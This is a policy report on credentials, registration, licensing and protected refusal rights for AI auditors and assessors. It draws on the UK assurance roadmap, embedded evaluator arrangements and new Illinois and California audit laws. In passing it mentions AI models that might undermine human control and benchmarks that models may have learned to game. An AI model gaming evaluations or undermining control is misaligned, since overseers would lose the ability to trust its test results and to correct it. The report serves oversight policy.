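# Credentials and Protected Refusal Rights for AI Auditors and Assessors

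## Who AI auditors and assessors are, and what it means to refuse

An AI assessor is anyone, inside or outside the company that built an AI system, who tests or judges the system's safety or its compliance with rules. An AI auditor is an assessor who examines a company or system against stated criteria and signs a formal conclusion. Demand for both is growing. Developers test their models before release, some customers want outside checks before they buy, and an Illinois law will require the largest developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. Most people who do this work need no credential for it. A California law already protects some employees who report dangers, but few assessors have a clear legal right to refuse work they think is unsafe.

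People often apply the word "auditor" to METR, a US nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR replied that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason for this caution. An audit needs criteria, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Auditors can already check a company's paperwork against a published management standard, but "assessor" is usually the more accurate word for those who examine the largest risks.

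### Who does the work, who pays and what they sign

Engineers who build AI systems are closest to any fault in them. The developer pays their salary, often with shares as well. They give only internal sign-offs, such as approving a colleague's code change, signing a line on a launch checklist, or writing a note to accept a known bug. A release may wait on these approvals, but they are not commitments to anyone outside the company.

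In-house evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find out how it fails) get their pay from the company whose models they test. They write up test results, and managers turn those into the documents about a model's risks that the company publishes under its own name. A tester's private doubts may be lost in the editing.

Outside testers are funded in different ways. Donors fund METR, and AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it had not so far accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. Commercial testers bill the client. According to *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a study by the UK regulators' forum DRCF, many of them also offer to fix the weaknesses they find, so one firm can sell both the testing and the repairs. Outside testers sign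 a report of their findings, which often goes only to the client.

Auditors from certification bodies check organisations against a published standard. For AI this is usually ISO/IEC 42001, which mostly covers how a company manages AI (its policies, responsibilities and reviews) rather than how a particular model behaves. The company seeking certification pays for the audit. The auditor signs a report with a recommendation, and international rules for certification bodies require a different person to decide whether to issue the certificate.

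Assessors placed inside a company are the newest group, and their terms vary widely. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The consultancy Accenture does similar work for Anthropic, but its funding is quite different. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, that Accenture is also a very large customer for Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

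OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, provides devices and desks, and must approve each team member. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

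The public reports these assessors sign are incomplete. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and could disclose that redactions had occurred. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps internal. Apollo Research, which describes its four-month project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work.

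All of this falls short of a sign-off, the signed approval that lets a system be released, used or declared compliant. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement on November 5, too late to hold up anything in July.

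*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, lists other proposed arrangements: independent verification organisations that would certify models against specific claims, a single testing entity, and a government body that would approve systems before release. Under the last proposal, the assessor's signature would become a full sign-off.

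### How many people this is

The best count comes from the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in November 2024, estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. "Assurance" is the British umbrella term for measuring, checking and vouching for AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* repeated the estimate in September 2025, rounding the workforce to 12,500.

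Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. DSIT left out nonprofits, universities and research institutes, so its count would not include an organisation like METR. The total also includes people who sell advice, training and software, so the number who ever sign a formal audit conclusion must be far smaller. The teams assessing frontier AI companies are tiny, with six people from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research at OpenAI.

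AI auditors and assessors are only loosely organized as a profession. In *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the trade association techUK says they lack an agreed competency framework, clear career pathways, and a professional body to set and uphold standards.

### Five words for a credential

People use the words for credentials loosely, which matters because only one of them, the licence, keeps anybody out of the work.

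| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A document recording that someone finished a course, passed a test or met a standard | The card a person takes home from a first-aid course |
| Certification (of persons) | A body's formal finding, after an examination, that a person meets a competence standard; others may still practise legally | A certified personal trainer, working in the same gym as trainers who never sat the exam |
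| Registration | Entry on an official list, with duties attached; it may or may not require proof of competence | A lobbyist who enters a name and a list of clients on a public register |
| Licence | Legal permission without which a person may not do the work | A bus driver's licence |
| Accreditation | An authority's finding that an organisation is competent to certify, test or inspect | A national accreditation service's approval of a laboratory that tests drinking water |

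Official usage is also inconsistent. The UK government says that regulated professions such as dentistry require professional registration, but by the definitions above, a dentist's registration is a licence, since nobody may practise without it. Accreditation belongs to organisations, so an "accredited auditor" is normally a person who works for an accredited body.

AI still has little in most of these categories. The roadmap found that certifications in AI assurance exist, but that their quality is hard to judge and none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service. At the time, UKAS was still piloting its accreditation of bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

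### Five acts that people call refusing

Suppose an assessor tests a model due for release on Friday and finds that the monitoring software misses a third of the harmful actions it should catch. Her manager wants to release the model anyway. She can respond in five different ways.

She can decline a task, for example by refusing her manager's request to write a summary that leaves out the finding. This withholds only her own labour, and a colleague may soon write the summary instead.

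She can also do all the work and withhold her sign-off. This does no more than record her opinion if the release doesn't need a signature, or if the manager can very easily get one from somebody else.

Ordering the work to stop is different because it is an instruction to other people, so an auditor can do it only if someone gave her the authority beforehand, as a city gives it to a building inspector. The terms Transluce published include no such power. Its staff can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive their unredacted findings.

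An assessor can resign with a public statement without anyone's permission, though a confidentiality agreement may limit what she can say. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, did this in May 2024, writing that safety had lost out to products. The public learns something from such a resignation, but the company loses an internal critic, who gives up her salary and her access to the evidence.

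Last, she can report the danger to an authority that can act on it. This is whistleblowing, and it differs from refusing because she need not stop working. She could sign the release form and still call the regulator the next day. Whistleblower statutes cover this act but may well not cover the other four.

Strictly defined, a refusal right is a legal or contractual entitlement to decline a task or withhold approval on safety grounds. A refusal is protected when the law also forbids retaliation for it (dismissal, demotion, loss of contracts or other harm) and provides a remedy. So a company policy that invites staff to "raise concerns" does not create a refusal right. An assessor who relies on such a policy may be protected for speaking up but not for refusing.

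### Whether a credential and a refusal right need each other

The case for joining the two runs in both directions.

A credential gives a refusal more weight. A manager can dismiss one engineer's objection as nerves, but it is harder to dismiss a certified assessor who cites a published standard and the clause that the system fails. A professional body can give evidence on her behalf, help pay for a lawyer, and discipline a member who signs in her place. Legal protection for refusals commonly depends on reasonable belief, which can be mistaken so long as a similarly qualified person could have held it. A recognised qualification also helps here, because without one a tribunal has to guess who counts as similarly qualified.

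In the other direction, a refusal right keeps the credential from becoming a rubber stamp. Some invented numbers show how. Say that 80% of the systems reaching an assessor are safe, and that she signs 95% of the safe ones and, because she misses some faults, 20% of the unsafe ones. The chance that a signed system is safe is then

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 95%.

Now let each refusal put her next contract at risk, so that she signs 90% of the unsafe systems. The chance drops to

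0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 81%,

barely above the 80% that anyone could have assumed without hiring her. Her skill and her certificate are the same in both cases. All that changed is what it costs her to say no.

Credentials and refusal rights can arguably each work alone. In many countries, warehouse workers need no diploma to refuse to drive a forklift with failing brakes. METR's staff disagreed with Anthropic in public without a licence to evaluate AI, because none exists. Donors' money and a contractual right to disclose redactions supported them as a professional body might have. Tying the right to refuse to a credential could do harm, since the engineer who first notices a fault will often not have one.

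Credentials may likewise be worth having without any refusal right. The UK government wants an AI assurance profession to raise quality and ease a skills shortage. Its roadmap plans a code of ethics and a competency framework but contains no refusal right. A better-trained tester finds more faults whatever her legal position, and a qualification that other employers recognise makes it easier for her to leave. However, Cotra's point about unsettled methods is a reason to doubt the credential itself, because an examination written today might certify people in benchmarks that AI models have learned to game.

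Which view is right seems to depend on the act. A refusal right can protect someone who declines a task even without a credential, as the forklift case suggests. Withholding a sign-off is harder to protect with only a credential or only a refusal right. If no credential limits who may sign, the manager can get someone else to do it, and a credentialed assessor without protection has a strong reason to give in. The METR example is evidence that assessors can be independent without a credential, but METR depends on donations, while most of the 12,572 people in the British count work for firms that depend on fees or AI sales.

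### The order of the work

Anyone building such a profession must first decide what kind of credential each job needs, because that determines who can sign and who can lose the right to sign. The new audit laws then set a minimum for the credential. The next steps are to establish competence standards, training, examinations, and rules that keep assessors independent of the companies they examine.

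The next topic is refusal. Before writing a new right, a drafter should know the designs that aviation, engineering, nursing and other professions have tried, and the scattered legal protection that some AI workers already have. Countries with few trained assessors, scarce jobs or slow courts need their own versions of the training and protection. Finally, the scheme needs a way to discipline assessors who sign what they should not, and a test of whether it catches unsafe systems.

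## Choosing between a certificate, a register and a licence

Before anyone writes an examination for AI assessors, the scheme's designers have to decide whether to credential the assessor, the firm that employs her, or the procedure she follows. Each option can fail. A certified assessor can join a firm that gives her two days for a job that needs ten. An accredited firm can lose its two best testers and keep its accreditation until the next inspection. A careless team can follow every step of a certified procedure and still do poor work, and the procedure may already be out of date when a new kind of model appears.

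The choice also determines who risks a penalty for a false report. If a certifying body can strike off an assessor for signing one, she has her own reason to resist pressure from her manager, and that reason remains when she changes jobs. Under accreditation, the firm has that reason instead, but its managers also want to keep the client.

Policymakers must separately decide how strict to be. A register without a competence test mainly helps a regulator find people and impose duties on them. California's legislators chose this approach for AI auditors. A licence is the strictest option, but it need not cover a whole occupation. For example, anyone may keep a company's books, but only a registered auditor may sign its statutory audit. The law could likewise require a licence only for signing legally required AI audits, leaving testing, red-teaming and research open to all.

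### Why the UK started with people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered professionalisation (certifying or registering individuals), certification of audit processes, and accreditation of firms. It put professionalisation first, mostly because it thought the market was too immature for the other two.

Process certification would put a quality mark on a particular procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test. Clients would know better what they were buying, and because the marks are based on international standards, British firms could use them abroad. But certification is slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also tend to combine procedures to suit each client, so there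 may be no single procedure to certify. And a mark can lead clients to think experts agree on a method when they don't. The government cited a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, and certifying a procedure built on one of those would make the problem worse.

The government doubted that one set of accreditation requirements could fit firms that do such different work. It thought the most practical step for now was certification of a firm's management system, which shows that the firm has an orderly way of delivering its service. Even for this kind of certification, the available standards are few and narrow.

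The government argued that certifying staff would help firms prove their quality and give newcomers a recognisable way into the profession. It conceded that the training a credential depends on is still patchy, that the line between AI assurance and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work is unclear, and that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might be premature. It therefore planned to start with a code of ethics and a competency framework and add a certification or registration scheme later, perhaps for auditors first, since auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

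This reasoning is a little inconsistent. If unsettled methods are a reason not to certify a procedure, they are also a reason not to certify a person, because an examiner has to know which answers are right. The best defence is probably that a person can learn better methods as they emerge, while a certified procedure stays the same until a committee revises it. The government also mostly deferred deciding how strict the requirements should be. It discussed regulated professions briefly but never considered a licence as a separate option.

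### What the consortium has produced so far

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched on 9 June 2026, is responsible for working out the details, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium. Other members include the accreditation service UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. BCS announced that the consortium has an initial term of one year.

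BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium owes by the end of that year:

- a skills and competencies framework
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people
- a statement of the information that assessors need from developers
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting British credentials to foreign ones
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

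The group working on growth will also consider whether to certify or register people and how to treat assessors who work inside developers.

The roadmap scheduled registration for after the code and the framework were finished, but the consortium must now design a registration process in its first year, so that people can show that they follow the code. If following the code is the only condition of entry, the register will list people who have promised to follow it, whether or not they can find a fault. The code is supposed to cover independence and could well require members to refuse unsafe work, but it cannot stop an employer from dismissing a member who refuses.

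After nearly six months, the consortium appears to have published none of the five items, though it is not yet late, as half of its term remains. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a September meeting, described work under way on the code, the framework and the information requirements. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, Buckley (2026) wrote on 30 November that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway" and pointed to a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. The centre may matter more than its name suggests, because better measurement would give examiners firmer material to test.

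### What practitioners said they needed

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already asked people in the field what a profession would require. Its study, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), draws on semi-structured interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, held between November 2024 and February 2025. Participants were recruited from audit firms, model evaluation teams, standards bodies, and organisations that sell training or certification. The sample is small, and some participants had a stake in the answer. Those who agreed to be named include the heads of ForHumanity and Babl AI, both of which train and certify AI auditors. Many interviewees suggested that their own organisation should certify the profession. The study is therefore better evidence of the problems practitioners face than of which remedy works.

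Nearly all of them favoured some kind of certification or accreditation. They agreed that the work takes technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, and that hardly anyone is deeply expert in all three. Most preferred a team of specialists to a set of generalists. This is a problem for the British choice to start with individuals, because personal certificates do not show that a team covers all three areas. Groves and colleagues noted that a firm seeking accreditation might have to show that its staff together cover the whole range. For individuals, they recommended modular tracks, so that a person could qualify in technical testing, for example, without also qualifying in law.

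Several interviewees worried about how long a certificate would stay useful. One said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Another pointed out that people who already do the work well don't need a further certificate. Groves and colleagues warned that if these people don't get certified, the certificate could come to mark its holders as beginners.

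The sharpest complaints were about standards. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, with either a tiny effort or an enormous one. Even an auditor with an excellent personal credential who applies such a standard will produce a finding that contains little information.

One interviewee, who worked on audit certification, thought the most direct route to a profession was a law requiring annual audits, and suggested starting in 2027. Two years' notice would give the field time to organise. Companies that expect an inspection every year also learn what to prepare, which forces everyone to define what an audit includes. Most of the other interviewees were wary of relying on regulation while governments were loosening it. One feared that heavy requirements would let the largest accountancy firms dominate the market, and thought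 the EU's Digital Services Act had already done so for audits of online platforms.

The Illinois audit law will partly test the proposal because it creates customers who need an audit every year, as the interviewee wanted, but only among the largest developers.

### Texas and the software engineers

An earlier attempt to license people who work on software suggests how much that customer matters.

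Texas had required a licence since 1937 for anyone who used "engineer" as a professional title. By the 1990s thousands of programmers were calling themselves software engineers without one. In June 1998 the state's engineering board recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it would issue licences. The board expected better education and better software to follow, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a sceptical paper written four years later. No software examination existed, so experienced applicants could qualify on their record and references.

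Opposition came quickly. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999) describes a proposal to make the board wait until a national examination existed and Texas had offered accredited degrees long enough for applicants to have earned one. The proposal failed, and the board went ahead without waiting.

The board had also asked two societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define what an examination should test, and they disagreed over the request. In 1999 the ACM's governing council said that licensing software engineers was premature and would do little for the quality or reliability of software. It argued that the field did not yet know enough for a licence to assure the public of anything, so a licence would give false comfort. A practical objection was that candidates would first have to pass a general engineering examination,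 with material on physical systems that many good programmers had never studied. In 2000 the ACM left the societies' joint committee on the profession to avoid appearing to condone licensing.

The IEEE Computer Society continued to support licensing software engineers. It developed a national examination with IEEE-USA, the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). The examination opened in 2013, fifteen years after the first licences. According to NCEES, the council that runs US engineering examinations, it drew 81 candidates over five sittings, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES discontinued the examination after April 2019.

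IEEE-USA InSight partly blamed the general engineering examination, as the ACM had predicted, and added that candidates who could pass it had a suitable alternative in the computer engineering examination. The larger reason was probably that few people needed the licence. Customers did not require a software engineer's signature, and state laws commonly exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, as most software engineers do.

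The scheme's failure does not fully vindicate the ACM. By 2013 the ACM's opponents had agreed on enough knowledge to fill an examination, and the scheme still failed, so immature knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. There were also too few licences to show whether they would mislead the public.

The Texas experience is a strong reason not to create an AI credential that no law, client or insurer asks for, or to borrow an entrance test from an older profession. If AI auditors must first qualify as accountants, many of the people who can find a dangerous capability in a model will not apply. The Texas experience is much less relevant to auditors whose signature the law requires, because the Illinois law creates the demand that software engineers never had.

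Even then, there may be too few candidates for a conventional examination. If the law covered ten developers, each with an audit team of six, the country would need 60 qualified people, most of whom would need to pass only once. NCEES reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. An examination only for auditors of frontier AI would fall below that threshold almost immediately, so it would need to share most of its content with a broader certificate or be replaced by an individual assessment of each candidate's work.

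### What licences do to quality, pay and supply

Economists have studied licensing in many occupations, and their results generally do not favour it, with one striking exception. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues, 2020) examined American midwives between 1900 and 1940. States and cities began to require licences at different times, so the study could compare the change in maternal deaths in places that had just introduced a requirement with the change over the same years in places that had not. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by about 7%, but its effect on infant deaths was less certain.

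Most other studies have not linked stricter licensing to better quality. *Occupational Licensing* (White House, 2015) reviewed 12 of them and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) used data from a platform where people hire tradesmen for home repairs. Customers gave much more attention to prices and reviews than to licences, and stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

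The costs of licensing are easier to find. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) used a national survey designed to measure licensing and found that 29% of US workers needed a licence and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones. Government certification had a much smaller effect on pay. A survey like this cannot fully separate the effect of a licence from the abilities of the people who obtain one.

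Comparing the same occupation in different places gives better evidence of what licensing causes. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing cut employment by more than a quarter and raised wages. Customers valued licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the rise in prices, but licensing still reduced the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12% on average. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared places on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by 17% to 27%.

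AI auditing is closer to midwifery than to home repair, where a homeowner soon learns whether the tap still drips and says so in a review. The buyer of an AI audit may not find out for years that it missed something, and the people harmed may have had no say in choosing the auditor. These are good reasons to want a licence. But a midwifery examiner in 1920 could ask about clean hands, clean instruments and when to send for a doctor, all of which were known to save lives. An examiner of AI auditors has no such list for the largest risks. The case for a licence therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can write an examination that identifies the auditors who catch more unsafe systems.

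### Too early, too cosy, too few people

The ACM's complaint that standards were premature applies more strongly to frontier AI, where Cotra's point about unsettled methods still holds. A certifying body can answer part of this complaint by examining candidates on settled subjects: statistics, handling evidence, conflicts of interest, and stating the limits of a test. It can also make certificates expire quickly. The resulting credential would be modest, but the public might read too much into it. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. A certificate should at least name the kinds of system and test that it covers.

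Capture by incumbents is harder to dismiss, and the UK is a current example. BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. It said in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations feature throughout the government's plan, and it now leads the body that will carry out the plan. BCS can point to public support. The Engineering Council summarised a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, from a BCS report, in which 82% agreed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. Only 50% said that an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding standards. Respondents give up nothing by favouring registration, so the survey is weak evidence that registration would work.

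BCS has a fair defence, because most people who know what a good AI audit looks like work for firms or institutes with something to sell, and a panel without them would write a poor syllabus. Dividing the work is a better protection than excluding them. One body would write the standard, several competing bodies would examine candidates against it, and UKAS would accredit the examiners. Kleiner and Krueger's results also suggest treating incumbents' support for a licence more sceptically than their support for a certificate, because a licence benefits them much more.

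The third worry is that a licence would leave too few auditors. A rough calculation shows what it would have to achieve. The number of unsafe systems that auditors catch is the number they examine multiplied by the share of faults they find. If a licence cuts the number of audits by the 17% to 27% that Blair and Chung found for labour supply, the share found must rise by a factor of between

1 / 0.83 ≈ 1.20 and 1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.37

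just to break even. Auditors who used to catch 60% of unsafe systems would have to catch between 72% and 82%. Perhaps a good examination could do that, but nobody has shown it for AI. The sum also assumes that developers release the systems nobody audits. Where a law forbids release without an audit, the shortage produces queues and higher fees instead, and pressure on the legislature to weaken the law.

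Requiring a licence only for the final signature would reduce the shortage, because unlicensed specialists could still do most of the testing under a licensed lead. A transitional licence for experienced people, as in Texas, would also help, but it should expire so that the scheme's least examined members can't stay in it for the rest of their careers.

On this evidence, voluntary certification is the sensible default today. A licence makes sense only for signing audits that the law requires, and only after trials show that the examination identifies better auditors. Firms that sign these audits should also need accreditation, because the competence lies in the team.

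| Work | What to qualify | How strictly now | What would justify a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing inside a developer | The person | Voluntary certificate | Proof that certified testers find more faults |
| Outside testing of frontier models | The person, by specialism | Voluntary certification that expires within two years | Test methods that different teams can repeat with the same result |
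| Audits that a law requires | The lead auditor and the firm | Registration of the auditor, accreditation of the firm | An examination that predicts audit quality; then license the signature |
| Audits of a company's AI management system | The firm | Accreditation | Regulators or buyers treating the certificate as evidence of safety |
| A narrow, repeatable test, such as one bias measure | The process | Voluntary certification | Evidence that the measure tracks real harm |

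## Meeting the legal requirements for AI auditors

Three US state laws passed in 2026 set terms for AI auditors: the Illinois audit law, a California law creating a register of auditors, and another California law creating an official title for more expert auditors. As the laws stand, a firm could meet the Illinois criteria and join the California register without any of its staff taking an exam. The EU AI Act requires more evidence of competence, but it requires outside assessment for few stand-alone systems.

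| Rule | Key date | What the auditor must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | 31 December 2026 | No agreed qualification | The company that hires the auditor |
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Independence, expert staff, insurance | A national authority |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", no financial interest in the developer | The developer, then possibly the Attorney General |
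| California SB 813 | 1 January 2028 | Criteria that a state agency has yet to write | The agency, for those who apply |
| California AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | Registration, a description of methods, independence, a competent team | Mostly nobody, until someone complains |

### An annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. These are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the two earlier state laws on frontier AI, in California and New York, contain no such requirement.

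The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for a safety framework, a published document on how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer decides most of the content and must then follow it. An audit can therefore show that a developer broke its commitments, but it may be easy to pass if those commitments were minimal.

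The third party must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster summarises this as competence in frontier model safety, which sounds stricter than the statute. The test applies to the firm, and no clause sets a minimum level of competence for the lead auditor. An accountancy firm that once hired a few former red-teamers might therefore qualify even if its partners know little about AI models.

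The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI safety. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". That is a slight exaggeration, since several organisations already do similar work.

No official approves the auditor in advance. The developer makes the first judgement by choosing a firm, and the Attorney General can sue later if the developer has not obtained the audit that the Act requires. The developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the Act contains no penalty for a careless auditor. Developers therefore have their own reason to ask for evidence of competence. A bidder should have ready its contracts with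 technical specialists and records of earlier safety evaluations. A voluntary certificate would be an inexpensive addition, though the Act gives it no special weight.

Once hired, the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and keep them confidential. The access clause does not mention models, so an auditor who wants to run her own tests on an unreleased model should have that access written into the contract.

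The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also name the people who did the audit and set out their methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor certifies the results with a signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

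### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California laws on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Only AB 1405 legally binds auditors. Its enacted text (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1405*) concerns "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

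This definition is broader than the one in the 2025 version of the bill, which covered only audits that another California statute required. No such statute existed, so the register might have had no auditors on it when it opened. The final definition also covers voluntary audits. It would probably include a check on whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires, but a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would probably count only if it were part of such a check. Much of the testing that METR and others do may therefore stay outside the register.

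The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Registration is formally a licence, but the agency does not test applicants' competence. The Act lists no grounds for rejecting an applicant who files the required documents, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

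The agency's duty to issue registration numbers starts on the same day as the ban, so a firm halfway through a voluntary audit on December 31 might have to stop until it receives its number. A saving clause protects audits that other laws already require by then. The agency could avoid the problem for other audits by taking applications during 2028.

Applicants must supply a business name and contact details, the California laws under which they audit, any certifications or accreditations they hold, and a description of their services in no more than 500 words. The most useful item is a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency will publish the procedure, though the auditor may redact trade secrets. Clients, journalists and rivals could then compare what different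 firms mean by an audit, which is hard to do today.

Each audit report must state the audit's scope, results and limits, including any gaps in the auditor's access to evidence. Where appropriate, it must suggest how to fix each deficiency. The auditor also signs and dates a statement that she conducted the audit in accordance with the Act. This statement is narrower than the Illinois signature, which certifies the results, but neither certifies that a system is safe.

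The auditor must keep her reports and the documents needed to support her results for at least ten years. This may clash with Illinois law, which lets a developer forbid her from copying or keeping materials. A firm that wants one audit to serve both states will have to agree with the developer on who stores the evidence and how the firm can get it back.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar an auditor from taking on an audit in which it has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count. An auditor also may not audit controls that it designed or operated, which is a problem for firms that sell both testing and repairs. It may not assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with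 the client while it lasts. The 2025 version would also have made them wait 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule.

Accountants must register too, but they get easier terms. A licensed accountant or accountancy firm that follows its own profession's rules automatically satisfies the Act's independence and competence requirements, as well as its requirements for report contents if the report addresses the same subject matter. Accountants will be the only AI auditors in California who had to pass an examination to practise, and that examination is mainly about accounting. Accountants are already moving into the field. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new product from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the certifier AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

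Any individual can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the Act forbids auditors to retaliate against their own employees for doing so. An auditor who violates the Act can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem. Complaints against accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the agency could also remove the accountant from the register. The Act itself sets no fine. Its investigation powers cover only registered auditors, so prosecutors would probably need another law to punish someone who sold audits without registering.

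### A title for expert auditors

SB 813, the second California law, creates the title of independent verification organisation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires the same agency to publish application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, can justify its choice of measurements, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must also disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, but the law sets no date for awarding the first designation.

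The law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or to hire one of these organisations, and it doesn't reserve any work for them. Its main legal effect is in court, where an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends customers' money to a fraudster, and the customers sue the developer. The developer can show the jury a favourable audit as evidence that it took care. The customers can reply that the audit never covered payments, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

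Designation might matter more if later laws rely on it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step towards audit requirements, and has predicted that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

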